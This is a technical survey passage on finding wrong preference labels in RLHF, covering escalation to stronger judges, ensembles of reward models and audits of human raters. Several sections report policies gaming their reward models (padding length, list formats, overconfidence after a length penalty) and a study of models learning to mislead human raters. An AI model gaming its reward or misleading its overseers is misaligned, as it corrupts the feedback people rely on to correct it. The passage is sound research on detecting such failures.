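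Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the comparisons in HelpSteer2 that the majority had voted against. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither response to such a prompt is much good, so reversing the label does not help. They also could not measure the true and false positive rates of any of the 13 methods, which determine whether a flag is useful, because no one knows which labels in these datasets are right.

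### What counts as a correct label

The two systems demand different things from a developer before they can start.

| | HyPER | RLTHF |
|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | Thousands of comparisons with both kinds of label, many trained reward models, a benchmark | Written criteria, and a model whose labels are mostly right |
| Sends to people | Kinds of comparison | Individual comparisons |
| Standard of correctness | Accuracy on RewardBench | The label a person gives |

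The company with the assistant for schoolchildren could start using RLTHF right away, but to use HyPER it would have to fit its own regression if children's questions differ much from the prompts in MultiPref.

RLTHF cannot detect when human labels are wrong. Suppose GPT-4o correctly chooses A on the aeroplane question, the reward model scores B slightly higher, and the comparison goes to a rater. There is a 55% chance that the rater chooses B, in which case RLTHF replaces the correct label with a wrong one and gives it extra weight.

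HyPER's best mix, by contrast, leaves out many human labels even when they are available, so the regression can learn that GPT-4 is the better labeller for some kinds of comparison. But it learns this only from RewardBench, whose creators checked the answers by hand. If the checkers believe the schoolbook story too, RewardBench won't penalize a reward model for preferring B.

A single human label is also a doubtful standard because it can depend on who answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref, even after setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers in annotation tasks express no genuine preference.

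Reward gaps do not reveal these splits among annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the combined ratings in HelpSteer2, where annotators rate responses from 1 to 5. The model predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two responses when annotators agreed on which was better, and 1.34 points when annotators had strong but opposite preferences. Because these gaps are so similar, RLTHF would treat many contested comparisons as settled.

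Sending the right comparisons to people may achieve little if they have no means of checking the responses. A rater who looks up how wings work has a good chance of choosing A, while one who relies on memory will often choose B. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had the same annotators curate three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and trained a reward model on each. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their data raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. The gain was 1.1 points when they had notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points under a full protocol that required a search engine for factual claims and let them consult language models.

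### Flags on prompts and flags on pairs

Gaikwad's calibration oracle marks contexts, so it gives one answer per prompt. That is enough in the two-world model, where each context has one fixed pair of responses. But a language model can produce many responses to the same prompt, and a labeller may judge some pairs correctly and others incorrectly.

Suppose the company samples ten answers to the aeroplane question, and one of them contains the schoolbook story. The ten answers form 45 pairs, and the story appears in nine. Flagging the prompt sends all 45 comparisons to the engineer, but a labeller who believes the story can make this mistake on only nine, so the other 36 are false alarms.

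Some labelling errors don't depend on the prompt. A labeller that favours longer answers mislabels comparisons where the better response is much shorter, and these can occur on any subject. If they are equally common for every kind of prompt, a flag based only on the prompt marks the same share of wrong labels as of right ones, so it is useless for finding the errors.

Disagreements between annotators give a rough idea of how often the pair of responses matters, and not only the prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues coded a sample of disagreements from MultiPref by hand, allowing several causes for each. They traced 20% to an unclear task in the prompt, which could be caught by flagging the prompt. The other causes depend on the responses: differences in length played a part in 38%, formatting in 20%, and errors in a response in 14%. These are causes of disagreement among people, not of mistakes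 by a model, but a labeller with a fixed preference for length or format will disagree with many people on the same pairs.

One practical advantage of flagging prompts is that it works before any responses exist, so a company can use it to decide which questions to put to experts. HyPER uses information about both the prompt and the pair, since it considers how similar the responses are. RLTHF flags only pairs.

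No one appears to have published a replication of either system, but several later projects choose comparisons by looking at the pair. Liu, Zeng and colleagues use human labels to find flaws in a reward model trained on machine labels. Their system retrieves up to eight similar comparisons from an unchecked pool when the reward model gets a human-labelled comparison wrong, and fewer when the model is right but unsure. Other language models then label the retrieved comparisons, with similar human-labelled ones as examples in the prompt. This can uncover a mistake that the reward model has learned thoroughly, which RLTHF's gaps cannot do, but only if people have correctly labelled something similar.

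In a single-round test, filtering with language models alone raised the benchmark average by 0.1 points over the starting model, and human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding the retrieved examples improved the language models' filtering by 0.9 points. Unlike Yeh and Li, Liu, Zeng and colleagues also got steady gains from reversing labels that their checks had rejected, which may be because those checks drew on human-verified data.

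Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, flag pairs with the help of outside models. Their method, WAPA, compares the cheap labeller's probability p that the first response is better with the average probability μ from three stronger language models. It estimates the cheap labeller's squared error as

$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2 = (p-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

The first term of the second form grows as the cheap labeller's probability moves away from the stronger models' probability, and the second term grows as the stronger models' probability nears 50%. If the cheap labeller gives the schoolbook story a 95% chance of being the better answer and the stronger models give it 10%, the score is 0.81 and the comparison goes to a person. If the stronger models also give it 95%, the score drops to 0.05. WAPA therefore catches the cheap labeller's confident mistakes only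 when the stronger models do not share them.

Each comparison in the data belongs to one simulated person, so the correct label is that person's own preference, and there is no disagreement between people to resolve. The developer can also favour certain people. Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of them directed more than a third of the human labels to their comparisons, leaving fewer for everyone else's.

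Ding and colleagues compared WAPA with a selector that already knew every answer, which shows how much is lost by estimating which labels to correct. Each method could correct 20% of the labels. On four datasets with equal weights, random selection achieved 25% of the perfect selector's improvement in label quality, choosing the comparisons on which the cheap labeller was least certain achieved about 33%, and WAPA achieved 56 to 57%. In a separate test that gave priority to some people, policies trained on the WAPA labels recovered 75 to 86% of the benefit of having every true label. All of these labels are synthetic, though, and each simulated person answers from a written profile, which is probably easier for the stronger models to predict than a real person.

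A model's errors may cancel across a whole dataset but not across the comparisons a learner selects from it, as *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose a model overstates the chance that people prefer the longer answer by 10 percentage points on physics questions and understates it by 10 points on history questions. With equal numbers of each, the learner correctly estimates the average value of length. If the learner rates physics comparisons as more informative and selects three of them for every history comparison, the average error becomes 5 points in favour of longer answers.

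NAOD chooses the pairs that a model labels, while a separate set of human labels anchors the estimate. It avoids pairs on which a change in what people want would look the same as a change in the model's bias. To learn that bias, NAOD, like HyPER, needs earlier comparisons with both human and model labels, and the study used 8,575 of them. Across 17 AI judges on Chatbot Arena data, NAOD reduced a measure of policy loss by 29% compared with the same method without the adjustment for bias. The effect on predicting people's choices was much smaller. NAOD correctly predicted 58.27% of held-out choices, compared with 58.21% without the adjustment and 58.22% with random pairs.

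## Asking a stronger judge when the reward model is uncertain

HyPER and RLTHF choose comparisons from an existing dataset, but during reinforcement learning the policy keeps producing new responses, and training has to wait until they are compared. A strong language model that reasons before it answers can serve as the expensive labeller, but even that is too slow to judge every comparison. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on batches of 1,536 comparisons with a judge that could handle 200 a minute, so judging them all would have added nearly eight minutes to every batch. They used a reward model for most comparisons and sent the judge only those the reward model was uncertain about.

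A reward model's own uncertainty can serve as an estimated flag that needs no labels beyond those used to train the model. It is useful only if the model tends to be uncertain where it is wrong.

### Two reasons for doubt

A reward model may give each of two responses a 50% chance of being better because raters split evenly on many similar comparisons, or because its training data contained nothing similar. More labels would soon improve the prediction in the second case, but would only confirm the even split in the first. Researchers call uncertainty from noisy labels aleatoric and uncertainty from missing data epistemic.

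Several models trained on the same labels can help to separate the two. Let p₁ to p_K be the chances that K models give to response A, let p̄ be their average, and let H be the entropy, which is 0 for a certain outcome and about 0.69 for a toss-up:

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The first term measures the total uncertainty in the average prediction. The second measures how uncertain the models are individually, so the difference is the uncertainty that comes from their disagreement.

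| Chances two models give to A | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 45% and 45% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The third row shows the aeroplane question after many labels, and the last row shows the same question if 95% of raters had believed the schoolbook story. Disagreement is zero in both rows.

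### A variance that grows with distance from the data

Xu, Lu and colleagues used a single model that estimates its own variance. Their reward model reads two responses together and predicts the difference in reward. It represents each comparison by a list of numbers f, and its uncertainty is

$$v = \sqrt{1 + 10\, f^{\top}\Sigma f}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = 0.001\,I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, f_i f_i^{\top}$$

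where the sum runs over the training comparisons and p_i is the model's predicted probability for each. Every training comparison shrinks the variance for others that resemble it. The value of v is close to 1 in familiar territory and rises with distance from the training data.

Suppose n training comparisons all have the same features, with f of length 1, nothing else in the data resembles them, and raters split 45 to 55. For a new comparison with these features, v is 2.24 when n is 10 and 1.02 when n is 1,000. With a threshold of 1.3, the flag stops marking such comparisons after about 59 labels.

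Xu, Lu and colleagues trained the reward model on 6,766 comparisons from HelpSteer2-Preference and used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as the judge. On two benchmarks, they compared sending the judge the most uncertain comparisons with sending it the same number chosen at random. Lowering the uncertainty threshold from 1.45 to 1.30 increased the share of comparisons sent to the judge.

| Benchmark | Share escalated | Accuracy, most uncertain escalated | Accuracy, random escalation |
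|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 9.2% of comparisons to the stronger judge was about as accurate as sending a random 42.5%. It took 245 seconds instead of 541, a smaller reduction than in the number of calls, because the judge took longer on uncertain comparisons.

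The gains during training were less clear. For each of 19,456 prompts, the policy generated four responses, and the system rewarded each response by its average advantage over the other three. This needs only differences in reward, so the judge's verdict could replace the reward model's prediction, as a difference of 2, 0 or −2. The table gives the trained policies' scores on two tests that use a language model to compare answers.

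| Share escalated | Arena-Hard, uncertain | Arena-Hard, random | AlpacaEval, uncertain | AlpacaEval, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% | 26.3% | 25.7% |
| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% | 26.5% | 26.0% |

Escalating uncertain comparisons did better than escalating random ones in all six cases. But the margin of error on each Arena-Hard score is about two points, and on MT-Bench, a third test, random escalation did better when the smallest share of comparisons was escalated.

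### A vote among twenty reward models

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, measure disagreement directly. AERO flags prompts, whereas Xu, Lu and colleagues flag pairs of responses. It samples 20 responses to each prompt and has 20 small reward models vote for the best one. If a share q_j of them vote for response j, the vote entropy is

$$-\sum_j q_j \log q_j$$

This is 0 when all 20 choose the same response, 0.50 when they split 16 to 4, and 0.69 when they split 10 to 10. If each chose a different response, it would be 3.0.

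AERO sets a new threshold for every batch of 128 prompts with Otsu's method, which image-processing software uses to separate dark pixels from light ones. For each possible cut, the method multiplies the shares of prompts on the two sides by the squared difference between their average scores, then picks the cut with the largest result. With scores of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, a cut after 0.1 gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.16, and every other cut gives less, so AERO would escalate the last three prompts.

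For each escalated prompt, AERO picks two responses for an expensive labeller to compare. The first is the response that a randomly chosen reward model scores highest, and the second is the one the reward models disagree about most when comparing it with the first. Singhal and colleagues call this labeller an oracle, but it is unrelated to the calibration oracle. For the remaining prompts, AERO uses the reward models to label the pair on which they are jointly most confident. The policy learns from both kinds of label, but the reward models learn only from the expensive labeller's, so they don't train on their own predictions.

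On average, AERO sent about 46% of prompts to the stronger judge, ranging from 19% to 66% in individual batches. With a Llama policy of 1 billion parameters, it used about 27,300 of the judge's labels over 500 rounds, compared with 45,300 for SEA, the most similar earlier method, and 64,000 for ordinary online training. AERO and SEA had about the same AlpacaEval scores, 11.7% and 11.5%. With a Qwen policy, AERO again used fewer labels and scored 15.3%, compared with 14.2% for SEA. However, AERO generates ten times as many responses as ordinary online training and took about 160 hours of processor time instead of 67.

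Singhal and colleagues tested the flag by escalating the same share of prompts at random and leaving everything else unchanged. Over three runs, AERO had a higher average win rate than random escalation at every label budget. Its ranking of prompts mattered more than its threshold, and it escalated more prompts than it needed to. The next table compares AERO with escalating fixed shares of the most disputed prompts.

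| Share escalated | Expensive labels bought | Win rate against the initial policy |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| Otsu's method, about 46% | 26,900 to 27,600 | 63.8 to 64.6% |
| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

Each fixed share had only one run, so the differences in win rate may be chance, but the smallest share clearly kept up.

Agreement among the reward models did not reliably mean they were right. Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of the labels that AERO had assigned without escalating, and only 76.4% matched the expensive labeller's choice. The reward models were most confident about these pairs and mostly agreed on these prompts. One reason for the errors may be that all 20 reward models are built on the same language model and score each response from the same features.

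The stronger judge in AERO was also a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Xu, Lu and colleagues report that this model gets only 46.6% of comparisons right in the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favors the worse answer. Escalating such comparisons in AERO would therefore produce labels that are less accurate than random guesses.

AERO also discards pairs as ambiguous when the reward models give them nearly even odds, roughly between 29% and 71%. With human labels, the comparison between A and B on the aeroplane question would fall in this range, so AERO would discard it without asking anyone.

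### A threshold with a guarantee

Neither system's threshold guarantees how often the unescalated labels are right. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides such a guarantee by using a held-out set of human labels to choose the threshold. Its system starts with a cheap language-model judge and accepts the verdict if the judge is confident enough. Otherwise it asks a stronger judge, and it gives no verdict if no judge is confident enough.

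The judges first need a usable measure of confidence. GPT-4's own probabilities were too high. In one dataset, they differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead show a judge five sample choices made by one human annotator, ask it to predict that person's verdict, repeat this for five annotators, and average the results. This reduced the gap to about 10 points.

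To set the threshold for one judge, they start with a very strict value and look at the n held-out comparisons that pass it. If the judge disagrees with people on k of them, the upper bound on its true disagreement rate is

$$R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

This bound is the highest disagreement rate at which the probability of k or fewer disagreements is at least δ. As long as it is below the rate the developer will tolerate, the developer relaxes the threshold and repeats the calculation. With made-up counts, a tolerated rate of 10% and δ = 0.1, the search could go as follows.

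| Confidence threshold | Comparisons that pass | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 26 | 8.7% | 11.1% |

The search stops at 0.90. A developer who looked only at the observed rate would also have accepted 0.85, and would break the promise whenever chance had made the judge look more accurate than it was. With several judges, the procedure divides δ among them and sets each judge's threshold using the comparisons that earlier judges passed on to it.

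Jung and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of held-out data, people agree with the accepted verdicts at least as often as the developer asked. They tested this on 1,000 random splits of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using 500 held-out labels each time. The system met a target of 85% agreement in 91% of splits and gave a verdict on 63% of comparisons. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts, and cheaper models supplied the rest. When GPT-4 judged every comparison, people agreed with it about 78% of the time. Setting a threshold for GPT-4 from the observed agreement rate alone met the target in only 54% of splits.

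The guarantee is an average over accepted verdicts. If the system accepts 60,000 comparisons at 90% agreement, up to 6,000 verdicts can disagree with people's choices, and they may all concern the same subject. If physics makes up 3,000 of the 60,000, the judge could disagree with people on every physics comparison and the guarantee would still hold.

The guarantee also concerns agreement with people, not correctness. A judge that correctly chooses A on the aeroplane question disagrees with most raters, so the procedure would count its verdict as an error and, if the judge was confident, tighten the threshold.

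The proof requires the new comparisons to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Jung and colleagues tested a case where they didn't, setting the threshold on responses from one group of language models and applying it to responses from another. The system still met an 85% target in 91% of splits, although it gave verdicts on only 55% of comparisons. The shift was mild because the prompts still came from the same kind of users and no model had been trained against the judge.

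Training a policy can cause a worse shift, because it can make the responses that the judge overrates more common. Suppose that 5% of the accepted comparisons are between a padded answer and a concise one, and that the judge disagrees with people on 60% of these and on 5% of the rest. Overall it disagrees on 7.75%, within a limit of 10%. If the policy learns to pad its answers, the overall rate exceeds the limit once the share of these comparisons passes about 9%, and reaches 21.5% when the share is 30%. The judge's confidence in each verdict need not change as this happens.

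### Three reward models that all prefer length

Suppose the company with the assistant for schoolchildren trains three reward models on its raters' labels, and the raters tend to choose longer answers regardless of quality. Each model learns to add one point of reward for every 100 extra words, and each also makes small errors of its own. The company sends a comparison to the stronger judge when the standard deviation of the three predictions exceeds 0.5. In both comparisons below, the concise answer is better by 1 point.

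| Comparison | Predicted advantage of the concise answer | Average | Standard deviation | Escalated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar topic, similar lengths | 1.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Familiar topic, other answer 200 words longer | −0.9, −1.0, −1.1 | −1.0 | 0.08 | No |

The flag sends the judge a comparison that the average already gets right, but not the one that all three models get wrong.

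Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as a formula. Split each model's error into a part c that all J models share and an independent part u of its own. Then

$$\text{variance of the average's error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The shared error c appears only in the first expression. Adding models shrinks the part of the error that disagreement can reveal but doesn't change the shared part.

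They also prove that no other calculation on the scores can do better. If the true quality of each response were higher by some amount, and every model's error on it were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical. The three models could therefore produce the same scores whether padding is a fault that all three overrate or something people value. Telling these cases apart takes information from outside the models, as expected from the data-processing argument.

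Correlated judges, like correlated raters, are worth a smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of judges has a correlation of ρ in their errors, J judges reduce the variance of the average as much as

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab estimated this at about 1.5 for a panel of four reward models. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because they measured errors against another model's scores, and that model's own mistakes look like an error shared by the whole panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a similar result for panels of language models in its title.

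Researchers saw shared errors in practice well before this theory. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on comparisons like those in training, but they disagreed more on responses optimised against them. Averaging their scores helped. In a summarisation task, summaries chosen from many samples by a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models that shared a pretrained base raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separately pretrained bases raised it to 90%.

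Some faults survived in every ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data had a list format, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they instead became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that growing an ensemble with a shared bias leads to the policy that is best for the biased average reward.

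Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation pushes responses far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They recommend uncertainty measures that account for distance from the data. The variance that Xu, Lu and colleagues use is one such measure, so it can flag an unfamiliar response even if every model would overrate it.

Distance does not help when the error is in the training labels. If the company reverses every label in the training set and keeps the same features, the best-fitting model reverses its predictions, so each p_i becomes 1 − p_i. The product p_i(1 − p_i) is unchanged, and so is v. The flag depends on how many similar comparisons the model was trained on and how evenly raters split on them, so it would mark the same comparisons even if every label were wrong.

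The results on RM-Bench, which sorts comparisons by how strongly style favours the wrong answer, are consistent with this. The table shows accuracy when 44% of all comparisons go to the judge.

| Part of RM-Bench | Reward model alone | Most uncertain 44% escalated | Random 44% escalated | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| Normal | 72.0% | 86.9% | 81.3% | 91.3% |
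| Hard | 44.9% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 78.9% |

On the easy part, escalating by uncertainty achieves 94% of the improvement the judge could bring, compared with 56% for random escalation. On the hard part, it achieves 60%, compared with 42%. Escalating by uncertainty still does better than random escalation where style misleads the reward model, probably because some of those comparisons are also unfamiliar, but most of the errors it misses are there. When only 2% of comparisons went to the judge, it did no better than random escalation on the hard part (45.5% against 45.6%).

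This may also explain why tests of disagreement have had mixed results. Afrin and Shihab note that in an early study of reward-model ensembles in 2022, Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons by disagreement was no better than choosing at random. AERO beat random escalation, but its labeller was a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same comparison, so random noise in the labels could not distort its choices.

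A developer who knows about a shared bias could try to remove it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's score while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence. The policy answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty shifted optimisation pressure from length to confidence, another feature the reward model scored too highly.

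They prove that no score on a fixed set of test comparisons can show whether a bias is gone or has moved, even if the test uses the true reward. The difference shows only in the responses a policy gives after optimisation. Among 30 published works on correcting such biases, they found none that reported enough to show its correction had worked. If the company corrected all three of its reward models for length, the models could still share the next fault and so agree with each other.

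### A judge with different training

The strong judge may not share the reward models' mistakes, because it learned from different data. RM-Bench supports this, since DeepSeek-R1 did far better than the reward model on the hard comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues also checked their policies with two evaluators, a large reward model trained on the same preference data and a general language model that had not seen those data. The general model revealed more cases in which further training made the policy worse.

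But it matters how different the judge is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or base architecture, or if both are accurate. The strongest available judge may therefore share its remaining errors with other strong models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also cites evidence that errors are correlated across providers, as well as an earlier finding that panels of small judges from different companies can reduce bias. On the aeroplane question, a judge from another developer may give the correct physics, or it may repeat the same schoolbook story that the raters learned.

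Some training methods discard responses when judges disagree about them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that this can remove cases where a single judge correctly detects a safety problem that the others miss. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* instead assigns each query to one of several reward models, starting with estimates of each model's reliability from preference data. If those data share a bias, the router will initially favor the models that reproduce it.

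Even an independent judge can correct only the comparisons it sees. In the example with three reward models, the judge would have preferred the concise answer, but it never saw the comparison because the comparison wasn't flagged. If the judge joined the panel and predicted an advantage of 1.0, the four predictions would have a standard deviation of 0.87, and the company would notice the conflict. WAPA produces its flag this way, using outside models that score every comparison. But if the strong judge has to score every comparison, the company no longer saves anything by escalating only the uncertain ones.

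A cheaper option is to send the judge a small random sample of the comparisons on which the reward models agree. This would gradually show how often they agree on the wrong answer. The results on the hard part of RM-Bench suggest that little is lost by moving some judge calls from the uncertain comparisons to this sample.

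## Measuring where human raters err with an audit

Comparing a random sample of people's labels with trusted ones can also show how often the labels are wrong. This audit gives estimates of the hard set's share α and the bias strength ε, and supplies the examples a developer needs to train an estimated flag.

### Raters checked against known answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge model outputs on problems with known answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. Three to five people working without a time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the other task, ten engineering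 and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. For each problem, a reference set of about 34 tests determined whether the program was correct.

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. They showed raters outputs from before and after RLHF without revealing which was which, and paid more for correct judgements. The last two columns show how often raters approved a wrong output for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

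| Task | Raters' error rate, before | Raters' error rate, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model made for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Raters spent slightly longer on each program after training (558 seconds, compared with 540), so reduced effort does not explain the errors.

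In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the training. The code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward models never saw the passages at all. Training could therefore reward a persuasive argument but not a correct answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose.

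They did not repeat the human study or run corrected training on the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Their results leave little support for the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. The table still measures how often these raters misjudged these outputs.

### What alpha and epsilon look like in practice

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers shows that there is a hard set of questions on which raters do worse than guessing, because otherwise their overall error rate could not exceed 50%. The hard set must make up at least 17% of the questions, and it would be that small only if raters were always wrong on it and guessed on the rest. Sampling error could lower this minimum to about 5%.

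A larger study gives a better idea of α. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people who could search the web checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from a realistic sample of answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual verdicts matched those of more careful raters 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of about 5.5 people per sentence matched 80.6% of the time.

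The majority does worse than it should if errors were independent. With five independent raters who are each wrong 24.9% of the time, the majority would be wrong on about 10% of sentences, but here it was wrong on 19.4%. The raters' mistakes therefore cluster on the same sentences. Suppose there are just two kinds of sentence, hard and ordinary, and five raters per sentence. Several combinations then reproduce both of the observed rates:

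| Bias strength ε on the hard set | Raters' error rate on the hard set | Raters' error rate elsewhere | Hard set's share α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% | 12% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 12% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 90% | 10% | 19% |

These figures are rough, because Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as an error and the number of raters varied. An auditor would need to know how many raters were wrong on each sentence to choose between the rows. But in every row, the hard set is much larger than the 1% assumed for the company whose assistant is for schoolchildren.

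An AI model's low confidence did little to locate the raters' errors. Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker, which judged each sentence 50 times and took the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the human majority was wrong 28.7% of the time. Flagging these sentences as likely human errors would catch about 22% of the majority's mistakes but also flag 13% of its correct verdicts.

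There is less evidence for preference data, because few of these datasets come with trusted labels. Song, Watson and colleagues (*First-Order In-Context Shapley*, 2026) audited 8,433 responses with the top helpfulness rating in HelpSteer2. Their method flags a response if showing it to a language model as an example makes the model worse at predicting other top-rated responses to similar prompts. They then paired flagged responses with similar ones that people had rated very low, and asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro whether both had the same flaw. Gemini confirmed that the ratings contradicted each other in 18 of 70 flagged pairs and 4 of 70 random pairs from the rest.

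The rate for random pairs is 5.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 14%. This is not an estimate of α for the whole dataset, because every pair already had similar responses with opposite marks. Gemini may also share some of the raters' mistakes.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out labels and raters' explanations of their choices are cheaper to collect than trusted labels, but cannot replace them. When Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed a random 10% of the training labels in HH-RLHF, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also had 50 people choose between pairs of responses, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. In 91% of 200 such trials they did not notice the swap, and many justified a choice they had not made.

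### Learning raters' biases from solved tasks

With enough known answers, a learner might work out how people err and correct for it on other questions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who moved through a grid looking for rewards. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones. Half of them also acted with random noise.

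The learner used 7,000 grids with known rewards to train a neural network to predict a person's moves from the rewards. It then searched for the rewards that best explained the moves on 1,000 other grids. Shah and colleagues scored the inferred rewards by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on them.

Averaged over 12 kinds of simulated person, the network obtained 89.5% of the possible reward when it learned the person's bias. The same network obtained 67.0% when it assumed that people planned perfectly, and 79.7% when it assumed that their only errors were random noise.

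The known rewards also removed the mirror-image problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. When Shah and colleagues trained the network and the rewards together, without known rewards or an initial assumption that people plan well, the result was only 2.6%. Starting from a network that imitated a perfect planner raised it to 86.4%.

The neural network was the weak point because it only approximated how a person plans. The next table compares it with an exact planning method that assumes people choose perfectly.

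| Simulated person | Bias learned from solved tasks | Exact method, perfect choices assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Overconfident | 82.1% | 97.5% |
| Short-sighted | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| Perfect planner with random noise | 91.4% | 8.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 89.5% | 71.9% |

An exact method with a slightly wrong assumption beat the learned method when the simulated person made no random errors, but failed badly when the person did. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for now, a learner needs some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

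The method also assumes that people plan the same way in every similar task. For the schoolchildren's assistant, the solved tasks would be comparisons with trusted labels. A learner could use trusted labels on cookery questions to detect that raters overrate a confident tone, then correct for this on physics questions. It could not use them to detect what raters believe about wings, because a bias of that kind appears only in an audit that covers that subject.

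### How many trusted labels an audit takes

Suppose the hard set holds α = 1% of the company's comparisons, and most raters get every comparison in it wrong. To find 100 errors, the company needs trusted labels on about 10,000 randomly chosen comparisons, which would also let it estimate α to within about 0.2 percentage points. If α is 20%, as it may be for fact-checking, 500 trusted labels are enough.

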